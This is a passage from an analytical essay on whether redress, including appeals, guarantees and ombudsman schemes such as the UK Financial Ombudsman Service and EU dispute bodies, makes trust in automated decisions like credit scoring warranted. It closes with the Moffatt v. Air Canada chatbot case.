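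The formula also assumes that the provider knows how much harm it does. If the lender thought the check would prevent only 50 wrongful refusals instead of 200, it would estimate D at £25,000 and wouldn't buy the check even if it had to pay for every mistake. DeBardeleben argues more generally that institutional safeguards can't make up for badly underestimating a risk.

It also matters which provider pays. If the courier's bank compensates her but only the scoring firm can fix its records, the firm has a reason to do so only if the bank passes on the cost or threatens to take its business elsewhere. Insurance can weaken the incentive in a similar way, though Shapiro reports disagreement about this. Some observers think insured organisations grow careless, while others think insurers make them more careful by inspecting them and charging more to those with bad records. A premium that stayed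 the same however many mistakes the scoring firm made would remove most of the firm's reason to avoid them.

Evidence from online shopping suggests that deterrence can work. *Reputation and Regulations* studied what happened when eBay introduced buyer protection, which refunds buyers when a purchase goes wrong. Sellers' quality rose, low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate, and the combined gains to everyone in the market rose by an estimated 2.9%. The premium buyers would pay for a seller with a reputation badge also fell, which fits the sociologists' idea that institutions can substitute for knowing the person one is dealing with.

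But eBay is an easy case, because a buyer knows whether the parcel came and whether it contains what she ordered. The first step towards a payment therefore nearly always succeeds. The courier, though, doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### Signalling

A guarantee can also help people tell good providers from bad ones, because it costs a bad provider more. Suppose two firms each score 10,000 applicants a year, and the careful firm causes 100 wrongful refusals while the careless one causes 300. If each promised £500 to everyone it wrongs and everyone claimed, the promise would cost the careful firm £50,000 and the careless firm £150,000. If a bank will pay £80,000 extra for guaranteed scores, only the careful firm profits from making the promise, so the bank can identify the careful firm by seeing which one makes it.

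If only one victim in ten manages to claim, the promise costs the careful firm £5,000 and the careless one £15,000. Both will make it for an extra £80,000, so the bank can no longer use it to tell them apart. A guarantee is therefore a good sign only if people can collect on it without much trouble. Shapiro describes an extreme case, in which swindlers assure investors that an impressively named insurance company has covered their money. The company has no assets, and sometimes the swindlers run it themselves.

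Some evidence suggests that guarantees sort providers in practice. *Buyer-Side Institution-Based Trust-Building Mechanisms* examined a large Chinese online labour market where clients could require a guarantee from freelancers bidding for a task. Tasks with this requirement attracted fewer but better freelancers, though the effect was weaker for complex tasks. Freelancers bidding under this requirement also wrote less detailed proposals, so clients knew less about how they planned to do the work.

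However, signalling does little to explain why a legal right to redress would give anyone reason to trust. If the law requires every scoring firm to compensate the people it wrongs, that duty doesn't distinguish good firms from bad ones. To signal its quality, a firm would have to promise more than the law requires. Even then, the signal would reach only the bank, because the courier doesn't choose the firm, and the bank may care more about borrowers who default than about good applicants it turns away.

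### Information

Complaints also reveal faults that nobody would otherwise find. When a lender turns someone down, a complaint may be the only thing that prompts anyone to check whether that person deserved a loan.

A low rate of complaints weakens error correction less than it weakens deterrence. If the scoring firm has put a stranger's debt on each of 60 files by matching people by name, one complaint could expose the error, and the firm could then correct all 60. A single payment of £500, by contrast, would put almost no financial pressure on the lender in the example above. But one complaint leads to wider corrections only if someone looks for the cause. If the bank apologises to the courier and lends her the money but doesn't pursue the error, the firm's records stay wrong.

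People also complain mostly about faults they can see. Knowles and Richards note that discrimination by AI systems is hard to detect, which makes people less likely to go to court over it. If the lender's model marked down everyone from one district, each applicant would see only her own refusal, which might look fair. Only an auditor with the whole set of decisions would notice the pattern, so complaints and audits tend to catch different faults.

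The institution's findings can help other people decide how far to trust the provider, but only if it publishes them. Knowles and Richards recommend announcing publicly when someone detects a harmful system and withdraws it, though a company might fear frightening its customers. Publication also affects whether trust is warranted, because if nobody outside the bank knows how complaints end, customers will trust it just as much whether it ignores every complaint or corrects every mistake.

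### Compensation

A remedy reduces the loss itself. An applicant to the British lender has a 3% chance of losing £500, an expected loss of £15. If the lender pays for 29% of its mistakes, the expected loss falls to £10.65.

If p rises slightly, to 0.31, the lender also buys the check. The applicant's chance of a wrongful refusal falls to 1%, and her expected loss after compensation to £3.45. In this example, most of what she gains from redress comes from the lower chance of a mistake, and only a small part from the money she might receive.

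### Is redress only a hedge?

A hedge, such as fire insurance, limits a person's losses if things go badly. Fire insurance makes it more sensible to live in a wooden house but gives no reason to think the house won't burn. One might say the same about redress. If the courier applies to the bank because she expects compensation for mistakes, she may be acting sensibly, but she isn't trusting the bank.

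Several theorists have argued along these lines. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) shaped the distinction between trust and reliance, pointed out that when we no longer trust people not to poison food in shops, we may still rely on their fear of security guards. The sociologist Mark Granovetter saw institutional arrangements such as contracts as substitutes for trust. Luhmann holds that we need trust only when the possible damage may be greater than the advantage we seek, and that otherwise we decide by calculation. If compensation were certain and complete, there would be no such damage and so, on his account, no need for trust.

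Shapiro replies to Granovetter that only arrangements that virtually eliminate uncertainty can replace trust. On this view, anything less, including familiarity and the threat of punishment, is a way of encouraging people to trust. This seems right about what the word "trust" means, and no real scheme of redress comes close to eliminating uncertainty. But Shapiro's argument doesn't show that redress gives anyone a good reason to trust.

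Whether a right to redress gives someone reason to trust depends on who pays. Suppose the courier could buy a policy from an unconnected insurer that would pay her £500 if a bank wrongly refused her. The policy would hedge her against a mistake, but the bank and the scoring firm would be no more careful, and she would be just as willing to apply to a terrible bank as to a good one. If the bank has to pay, she has some reason to expect fewer mistakes, and that reason disappears if the bank stops paying. Trust on this basis can be warranted, because it depends on something that makes the bank more trustworthy.

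This reply fits the political scientist Russell Hardin's account of trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that one person trusts another when she thinks he has reason to treat her interests as part of his own, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. A liability to pay creates such a reason artificially. A provider that pays with probability p has reason to count a fraction p of the customer's loss as its own, so the lender with a p of 0.1 counts £50 of each £500. Hardin himself might not have called the result trust, because he doubted that most people know enough about large institutions to trust them and thought that the law often lets people cooperate without trusting each other.

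So the objection holds when someone other than the provider pays the compensation, but it is much weaker when the provider pays. But Baier's distinction still has some force. Someone who cares about the courier will be careful even when nobody would notice a mistake. A bank that acts only out of fear of complaints has no reason to prevent harms that nobody complains about, so people who trust it because of redress have no grounds to expect it to.

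### Can accountability damage trust?

Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, argues that many of the measures meant to restore trust undermine it. She was writing about British public services, where targets, audits and complaint procedures had multiplied. Professionals had less time for the people they served because they had to record what they did and gather evidence to protect themselves against even far-fetched complaints. Hospitals had reason to treat the patients who would shorten waiting lists fastest, and schools had reason to choose easier exams. She predicted "defensive medicine, defensive teaching and defensive policing". Shapiro had argued that liability can similarly lead doctors to order unnecessary tests and managers to shield themselves from bad news.

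O'Neill is equally sceptical of transparency. She observes that trust seemed to fall as openness increased, and argues that large amounts of information don't help people who can't trace a claim to its source and check it. This fits the experiments in which explanations helped people catch mistakes mainly when the explanations contained something easy to check.

Her evidence that accountability reduced trust is weak, for a reason she gives herself. She points out that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as the new forms of accountability. But she also argues that such reports show little, because people who tell pollsters they distrust the police still call them when they're in trouble. If the polls don't show that trust fell, they can't show that accountability made it fall. Her claim that accountability distorts work is more convincing, and that distortion would reduce trustworthiness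 whatever the polls showed.

Something similar could happen with AI. If the lender had to pay for wrongful refusals but faced no penalty for lending to people who couldn't repay, it would approve more loans than it should, and some borrowers would end up in debt they couldn't manage. If a regulator ranked lenders by the number of complaints they received, the easiest way to climb the ranking would be to make complaining harder. If the developer of a medical chatbot were liable for bad advice but not for withholding good advice, it would have an incentive to make the chatbot tell everyone to see a doctor.

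O'Neill wants to keep accountability, but in a form she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work itself, and institutions keep some freedom to run their own affairs. A good ombudsman or appeal panel that hears both sides of a particular case is closer to this than a league table is. But she also lists complaint procedures among the things that had proliferated, and one that only produces paperwork for a regulator would deserve her criticism.

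### Who guards the guardians?

If the courier trusts the bank because an ombudsman can make it pay, she has to trust the ombudsman, and if she trusts the ombudsman because a court can overrule it, she has to trust the court. Shapiro doesn't think this regress has an end. Guardians have expertise and discretion that the public can't easily check, which is also what made the organisations they oversee hard to trust. She asks who guards the guardians and answers, "Trust does." O'Neill agrees that at some point we just have to trust.

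Shapiro's examples show how guardians fail. A company pays the accountants who audit it, and a single client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest bad report can put the firm out of business. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Promises of compensation have a further weakness, because a guarantor that was solvent when it made the promise may not be when someone needs the money.

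The regress is as much a problem for transparency as for redress, because someone also has to vouch for the program that produces an explanation or for the auditor who reads the documents. O'Neill argues that information in general does little for trust unless people already trust those who sort and assess it.

A chain of guardians can also be worth having even if it never ends, as long as each one is easier to judge than the last. Checking a credit model takes data and statistical skill, whereas an ombudsman can be judged partly by how many complaints it upheld, how long it took, and whether the providers paid. The courier probably won't check this herself, but a journalist or a consumer group can do it without understanding the model. These figures can mislead, since an ombudsman might uphold few complaints because the banks behave well or because it favours them, but someone could read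 a sample of its decisions to find out which.

Having more than one guardian can help if they work independently. Suppose an auditor and an ombudsman each miss 30% of a scoring firm's faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults escape both. If they both rely on the same documents from the firm, they may miss the same 30%. Shapiro notes that overlapping guardians sometimes provide a safety net, but that at other times one guardian's failure sets off failures in the others.

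None of this will persuade everyone. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites research that ties people's trust in AI to their attitudes towards governments and corporations, and a finding that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. Someone who thinks officials are biased may not be reassured to hear that an official will review the machine's decision. The paper also cites Busuioc and Maggetti's argument that governments should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. By that standard, people who distrust a complaints body that rarely finds against anyone may be well calibrated.

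Even an honest and competent complaints body could also come to favour providers. Shapiro borrows a distinction from legal sociology between "repeat players", who deal with an institution many times, and "one-shotters", who deal with it once. The scoring firm may appear before the same ombudsman hundreds of times a year, while the courier will probably appear once. The firm will learn which arguments succeed, get to know the staff, and have a say whenever the rules are revised.

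## Do people trust AI more when they can appeal?

In surveys and experiments, people like having a right to appeal and usually judge decisions more favorably when they have one. But a right to appeal could reassure a bank's customers without changing how the bank behaves, or make the bank more trustworthy without changing what customers think of it. There is much less evidence on whether people can tell an appeal that works from one that doesn't, and the extra trust is warranted only if they can.

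### What people tell surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. One question asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and allowed multiple answers. Laws and regulation came first at 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing AI decisions came second at 65%, and 61% chose information on how AI had made a decision about them.

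So most people want appeals, but the survey doesn't show that they want them more than explanations. Respondents gave nothing up by ticking a box, so the four-point gap is a poor guide to which they would choose if they could have only one. In another question, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, while only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation.

Many respondents also knew little about the systems they were judging. Only 24% had heard of AI tools that rate how likely someone is to repay a loan. And because 63% are uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, some who feel "more comfortable" might still be uncomfortable enough to avoid the system if they could. The survey measured feelings rather than behavior, so O'Neill's remark about people who distrust the police but call them anyway applies here too.

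### A refused loan

The closest experiment to the courier's case comes from Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people online to read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had just rejected with the help of an algorithm. Everyone saw which facts the bank had asked for, such as income and credit score. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the story in four ways:

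- Half of the participants read how much each fact had counted and what would have got the loan approved. The others got no explanation.
- Half read that a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. The others read that the process was fully automated.
- A third read that Kim couldn't appeal. Another third read that Kim could object and send new information, which the original decision-maker would then consider. The rest read that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to decide afresh.
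- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

Participants then rated two kinds of fairness on a scale from −3 to 3. Informational fairness is whether the bank told Kim enough, in a form Kim could understand. Procedural fairness is whether the process was consistent, unbiased, open to correction and so on.

Explanations raised informational fairness and the chance to appeal raised procedural fairness, both by a large amount for studies of this kind. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The researchers had expected the effect of appeals to depend on whether Kim got an explanation, since people need grounds for an appeal, but found no sign of this. Procedural fairness predicted how fair people found the process overall about three times as strongly as informational fairness did.

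Much of this apparent benefit of recourse came from a single question, whether Kim could get the decision corrected. People who had just read that Kim could appeal naturally said yes. The average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, and −0.81 or −0.65 with one. The average for whether Kim could influence the outcome was −1.69 without an appeal and about −1.25 with one. People who read about an appeal therefore thought that Kim had little say, rather than almost none. Appeals also didn't replace explanations for participants, since 115 of the 133 who saw no explanation asked for one in their comments.

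The study measured perceived fairness, which can affect trust but isn't the same thing. Participants had no money at stake and never learned whether the refusal was a mistake or how an appeal would have turned out. A bank that never reversed a decision would therefore have scored as well as one that corrected every error. In an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, none of the appeal designs made people think an algorithm's decisions were fairer, so whether appeals improve perceived fairness at all may depend on the setting.

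### Who decides, and who reviews

In a later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists, then gave 223 people a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, a civil servant decided after seeing the system's output. People rated the civil servant with AI as much more able than the AI alone. They also rated the civil servant with AI as more benevolent, though the average was still below the midpoint of the scale (−0.49, compared with −1.68 for AI alone).

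The bank employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure, whereas the civil servant judged every case. The two studies also measured different things, so it's hard to know which difference explains the results. Neither study tested who should hear an appeal, because in both the human took part in the original decision.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, build on the finding that people generally prefer a human to an algorithm as the reviewer of an appeal. They suggest that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a good outcome, and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. Interaction mattered because it let people influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer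 understood them.

If this is right, some of the attraction of human review has little to do with accuracy. The courier wants to influence the reviewer because the facts are on her side, but a persuasive applicant with a weak case also wants that influence. A bank could offer a sympathetic reviewer who gives in to whoever argues best, and people might prefer that reviewer to one who gets more cases right.

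*Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020) summarises older research on human decisions, which found that people think it less fair to appeal to the original decision-maker than to a new one. In the loan experiment, Kim's two kinds of appeal scored about the same. But the original decision-maker would consider new information, while the new reviewer would see only what Kim had already sent. Some people may have valued having a new reviewer, and others the chance to add evidence. The courier needs to add evidence, because a new reviewer who reads the same file will find the same unpaid debt.

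### Being heard

The idea that people care about process as well as results comes from research on procedural justice, which began with courts and other human authorities. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people accept authority largely because they think it treats them fairly. He found that even people who were left worse off were willing to comply if the process was fair, as Martin and Waldman (2022) recount in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*

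This matters for any complaints body, which has to turn many people down. But one experiment suggests that people value a hearing even when it can't change the outcome. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students give their opinion before the experimenter set their work goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

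One explanation is that people value the respect a hearing shows them for its own sake. If so, a provider could improve its reputation with a complaints form that nobody acts on. A field experiment on data privacy raises a similar worry. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, reports that people allowed more use of their data when consent forms gave them more information and control. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may have reassured them.

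People who use a bad appeal process notice its faults. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of them had trouble with the process, including a lack of instructions and appeals that got no reply. But users who have never appealed benefit from this experience only if they hear about it, because the appeal button looks the same whether or not anyone reads the appeals.

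### Guarantees in online markets

In markets, researchers can observe what people do with their own money. *Reputation and Regulations* found that eBay buyers paid a smaller premium for sellers with a reputation badge after the site introduced buyer protection. Buyers seem to have become more willing to deal with sellers who had no badge, and since quality also rose, their extra trust was at least partly warranted.

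Evidence from Eachnet, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay, suggests that protecting buyers can instead reduce trust. In a model by Jin, Liu, Zhou and a co-author (2013), buyer protection makes people more willing to buy, which attracts more dishonest sellers and leads those already there to cheat more. Trust can then fall. The researchers found that the Eachnet data fitted the model, with buyers giving less favourable ratings when protection was stronger.

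An invented example shows how this could happen. A fraudster spends €1,000 setting up a convincing shop, planning to take €50 from each customer and send nothing. Without protection, only 10 people risk buying from an unknown seller, so he would take €500 and lose money. With protection, 60 people buy and he takes €3,000. If the platform refunds the buyers out of its own funds, protection makes his fraud profitable. If it recovers the refunds from him, he loses his €1,000.

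The two markets may have differed partly because of who paid for the refund, though other differences could also explain it. The same risk would arise if a public fund compensated people wronged by AI systems without any contribution from the providers. Banks and customers might then worry less about errors, and a careless scoring firm would find it easier to sell its scores.

### Bad outcomes and bad systems

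If offering an appeal raised trust in every system by the same amount, no matter how badly the system performed or how rarely appeals succeeded, the extra trust would be unwarranted.

Martin and Waldman come closest to testing this, in nine online surveys of roughly 400 to 500 people each in the United States. Respondents read short descriptions of decisions by a computer program, such as whom a shop hires or which insurance claims a company pays, and rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The descriptions varied in whether the result was good for the person concerned, whether the person could appeal to a review board, and whether the program had partly relied on something irrelevant, such as the person's race or the day of the week.

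| Description of the decision | Average rating without an appeal | Average rating with an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 33 | 36 |
| Bad result | −4 | 18 |
| Partly based on day of the week | −22 | −13 |
| Partly based on race | −34 | −32 |
| Partly based on race, good result | −34 | −25 |
| Partly based on race, bad result | −44 | −33 |

The option to appeal raised the rating of bad results by 22 points and of good results by only 3. This makes sense because people who get what they want have no reason to appeal. The size of the effect is less certain, because the ratings with and without an appeal come from separate surveys. In the survey that included both results and safeguards, the option to appeal raised ratings by about 8 points more than only a notice that a computer had made the decision.

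Other safeguards did worse. Compared with a notice, an annual independent audit lowered ratings by about 3 points in one survey and raised them by about 3 points in another. An impact assessment lowered ratings. Mentioning an audit did little to make people accept a decision, though Knowles and Richards may still be right that public trust in AI should rest on auditors.

A bad result can come from a correct decision, however, as when a company rejects a false insurance claim. So the first two rows don't show whether people trust inaccurate systems more when they can appeal. The rows on race and the day of the week are better evidence, because they describe a system with a real fault. Ratings of these systems all stayed well below zero even when people could appeal. This is encouraging, but the researchers told people about the fault, whereas nobody tells the courier's neighbours that her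 bank's scoring firm mixes up people with the same name.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied both the system's accuracy and whether people could appeal, and no such study from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find. Such an experiment would need to put people in the courier's position, with something to lose, and let them choose whether to depend on the AI.

For example, participants could transcribe a recording and then choose between a certain €8 and letting an AI grader assess their work. If the grader passes them they get €10, and if it fails them they get nothing. Suppose that all of them do the work well, so that every fail is a mistake. One grader wrongly fails 5% of people and another 30%. Some participants have no appeal, some have an appeal that corrects 10% of the mistakes, and some have one that corrects 80%. The average payment from choosing the grader would then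 be:

| | Grader wrong 5% of the time | Grader wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | €9.50 | €7.00 |
| Appeal corrects 10% of mistakes | €9.55 | €7.30 |
| Appeal corrects 80% of mistakes | €9.90 | €9.40 |

A good appeal is worth 40 cents to someone facing the accurate grader and €2.40 to someone facing the inaccurate one, so it *should* raise people's willingness to use the inaccurate grader more. If appeals help bad systems most, as Martin and Waldman found for bad results, that doesn't show that people are gullible.

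The inaccurate grader with the weak appeal is the revealing case. Choosing it earns people €7.30 on average, so they are better off taking the €8. If many more people choose this grader than choose the inaccurate grader with no appeal, the mere existence of an appeal has misled them. Researchers could run the experiment twice, first telling people only that they can appeal, then telling them how many mistakes past appeals corrected. If people make poor choices only in the first version, regulators could do a lot of good by requiring providers to publish the results of appeals.

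My guess at the outcome would be worth little, because the evidence conflicts.

Lind's students valued a hearing that could not change anything, which suggests that even a weak appeal would attract people. But the people who read about Kim doubted that an appeal would give Kim much say.

The experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the two graders in how much an appeal raises their uptake. Yurrita and colleagues had 267 people spread over 24 versions of Kim's story, or about 11 for each.

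It would also leave out the main way redress is supposed to work, because the graders' error rates are fixed. In a second stage, other participants could play the providers, who would choose whether to pay for a more accurate grader and would bear the cost of successful appeals. If providers buy the better grader only when appeals often succeed, and the people being graded trust providers more only in that case, then appeals would be producing warranted trust.

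## What do ombudsman schemes deliver, and could one work for AI?

An ombudsman settles complaints against organisations without the cost and formality of a court. Some already hear complaints about automated decisions, and their records show how often people win, how long they wait and whether organisations comply with the rulings. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up to resolve disputes between financial firms and their customers, comes closest to what the courier would need.

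### A complaint, step by step

If the courier lived in Britain, her complaint about the refused loan would go like this:

1. She complains to the bank, which has eight weeks to give her a final response, according to the consumer website MoneySavingExpert.
2. If she is unhappy with the response, she has six months to go to the ombudsman, as Unbiased's *What is the Financial Ombudsman Service and what does it do?* explains. She can also go if the eight weeks pass without a response. She pays nothing and needs no lawyer.
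3. An investigator asks both sides for evidence and sends them an assessment, usually with the aim of doing so within 90 days. If the bank doesn't supply evidence in time, the investigator can decide without it. Most cases end here because both sides accept the assessment.
4. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman looks at the case afresh and issues a final decision.
5. If she accepts the decision by the deadline, the bank must carry it out, and she probably can't sue over the same complaint. If she rejects it or doesn't answer, it binds nobody and she can still go to court.

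Ombudsmen decide what is "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we resolve complaints* explains that they take account of the law, regulators' rules, industry codes and good practice at the time, but may reach a different result from a court. They can tell a firm to correct a mistake, or to pay for financial loss and distress. The Service can award up to £455,000 for complaints received since April 2026, or £205,000 if the firm's mistake dates from before April 2019.

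Neither side can appeal against a final decision, but either can ask a court to review whether it was lawful. Few customers could afford to do this, though banks can. Norman (2026), in *FOS on the hook for millions in legal fees*, reports that the ombudsman will pay well over £1 million of large banks' legal costs after a High Court ruling.

The courier never needs to know anything about credit scoring. She says what happened, and the bank has to justify itself to someone who can rule against it.

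### Who pays

Firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026), they paid £72.2 million through an annual levy and provided most of its remaining funding through fees for each case. A firm gets three free cases a year, then pays a standard fee of £650 per case, whether it wins or loses. Seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fees.

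The fee can deter carelessness even when compensation is small. In the earlier example, a lender could spend £30,000 on a better data check to prevent 200 wrongful refusals, each of which costs an applicant £500. The check saves the lender money if each wrongful refusal costs it more than £150 on average. Suppose half of the complaints that reach the ombudsman succeed. Each complaint then costs the lender an average of £900, which is the £650 fee plus half of the £500 compensation. The lender will buy the check if more than one in six wrongly refused applicants goes to the ombudsman. Without the fee, more than 60% would have to do so.

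But the lender also pays the fee when a customer it rightly refused complains, so it may find it cheaper to pay off that customer than to defend its decision. The incentive is also weaker for eight large groups, including Barclays and HSBC, which pay in advance for their expected caseload. Their bill changes only if the actual number of cases is more than 5% higher or lower.

### How often people win

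| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 305,918 | 214,872 |
| Complaints resolved | 227,445 | 224,261 |
| Upheld in the customer's favour | 34% | 30% |
| Resolved within three months | 42% | 46% |
| Awaiting resolution at the end of the year | 163,393 | 157,990 |

In 2025/26 the ombudsman resolved 77% of cases within six months. That year's speed figures leave out complaints about commission on car loans, which make up most of the 92,956 cases it couldn't progress because legal and regulatory questions were unsettled. In April to June 2026, the latest quarter with figures, it closed 51% of cases within three months and upheld 26%, or 30% without the car loan commission cases (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026).

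The share of complaints upheld is a poor guide to how well firms behave. Firms can settle strong complaints before they reach the ombudsman, which leaves weaker ones in the figures. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our process* explains that if a customer accepts a firm's early offer after the case has reached the Service, the case doesn't count against the firm in its company statistics. The upheld share also differs from the payment probability, because it leaves out everyone who never complained.

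In the ombudsman's own survey, 59% of customers who came to it directly had confidence in its service, though it upholds only 30% of complaints. The two figures cover different groups, but they fit the finding that people can accept a decision against them if they think the process was fair.

### Refused loans

The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its final decisions, and several concern people in almost the same position as the courier. In September 2025 the Royal Bank of Scotland automatically declined a loan application from Mr V, who said his credit score was excellent. In *DRN-5954784*, the ombudsman rejected his complaint. She could check whether the bank had applied its lending criteria fairly, and saw nothing to suggest it hadn't, but she couldn't make it disclose why it had refused him.

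In an earlier case, *DRN-4919993* (McMahon, 2024), the lender told the complainant only that he didn't meet its criteria, but it did tell the ombudsman its reason. The ombudsman found the reason "objectively justifiable" but wasn't able to share it with the complainant.

These decisions show how the courier could lose. The bank would tell the ombudsman about the unpaid debt, which would look like a good reason to refuse her. The ombudsman would find that the bank had applied its criteria correctly, and she would never get the chance to say that the debt was someone else's. She could still find the mistake if she thought to ask a credit reference agency for her file, as anyone in Britain can.

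Even a successful complaint might not get a faulty system fixed, so complainants who want that may have to start again elsewhere. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5720066*, a man who had been refused a £10,000 loan by the same bank objected to its automated process. The ombudsman replied that she had no power to change a bank's procedures, and that this was a job for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *202400399* (2024) describes another man, who blamed his refusal on "bots". After losing at the ombudsman, he complained to the regulator that automated lending was a systemic problem.

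These few decisions show that an ombudsman's power over the firm is much less useful when only the firm and the ombudsman know the reason for a decision. They are too few to show how often complaints about automated refusals succeed.

### The reforms of August 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service confirmed new rules in *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). Since 1 October it has had wider powers to dismiss complaints without deciding who is right. For instance, it can dismiss a complaint better suited to a court, or one from a customer who has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The draft had required the financial loss to be "material" too, but the ombudsman dropped the word because a small sum can matter a great deal to someone on a low income.

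The new rules also make clear that ombudsmen judge a firm by the standards in force when it acted. Firms wanted "good industry practice" removed from those standards, but consumer groups wanted it kept. The ombudsman has kept it while Parliament considers a bill on the subject.

In 2027, the Financial Ombudsman Service will add a registration stage so that complaints reach an investigator only when they contain the necessary information (Lewis Silkin, *Financial Ombudsman Service outlines next phase of service reforms*, 2026). Incomplete cases now take over three weeks longer to get a first assessment. But in a survey for the ombudsman, about a quarter of people said having to provide information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. If the people who drop out have good cases, the ombudsman will appear faster, but firms will pay for fewer of their mistakes.

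The bill could matter more than any of this. It would require the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly if the firm had met its obligations under the regulator's rules, as the regulator intended them. Firms would gain certainty, and the regulator could settle a question once for thousands of customers. But rules on AI often lag behind its use, and ombudsmen would have less room to call a result unfair when the rules allowed it. The bill would also require the ombudsman to ask the regulator about ambiguous rules, which might help close such gaps.

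### Decisions that platforms can ignore

The European Union has set up something similar for social media. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, users can take disputes to independent bodies that national regulators have certified. They can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave harmful content up, and platforms often automate these decisions. Platforms pay the costs and must engage in good faith, but they don't have to follow the bodies' decisions.

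Users can also appeal to the platforms themselves, which handle far more cases than the outside bodies do. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or about 50 million. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Volumes have grown since. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

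| Appeals Centre Europe's decisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Found for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. People tend to dispute the decisions that look worst, so this doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong.

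In most cases the user won by default, because the platform hadn't sent the content. A default decision has no reasoning behind it, and the platform can ignore it. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, the centre reviewed the content in fewer than 150. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a report on the centre's first year, YouTube disputed some of the blame, objecting that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for YouTube to share users' data.

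The centre has no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, but User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, does. Eder, Russo and colleagues report its figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Some of them work for User Rights, which has an interest in the system's success, but the figures are not flattering. Platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases, including cases in which it agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. People who complained about Meta's platforms got what they wanted less than 7% of the time.

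TikTok's record shows that a provider can comply without being forced to. But a user can't know in advance whether a platform will, and the platforms least willing to correct mistakes are free to ignore the decisions. Trust is warranted only if the remedy also reaches people who deal with bad providers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A small claim in Canada shows what a body with binding power can do with very little technical evidence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

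Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada admitted that the answer was misleading but still wouldn't pay, so Moffatt took a claim for about C$880 to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

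The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024) rests on negligent misrepresentation, an old rule about careless statements. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. It made no difference that the correct policy was elsewhere on the website, because customers have no reason to think one part is more accurate than another.

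The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, even though the airline had provided no information about what kind of chatbot was involved.

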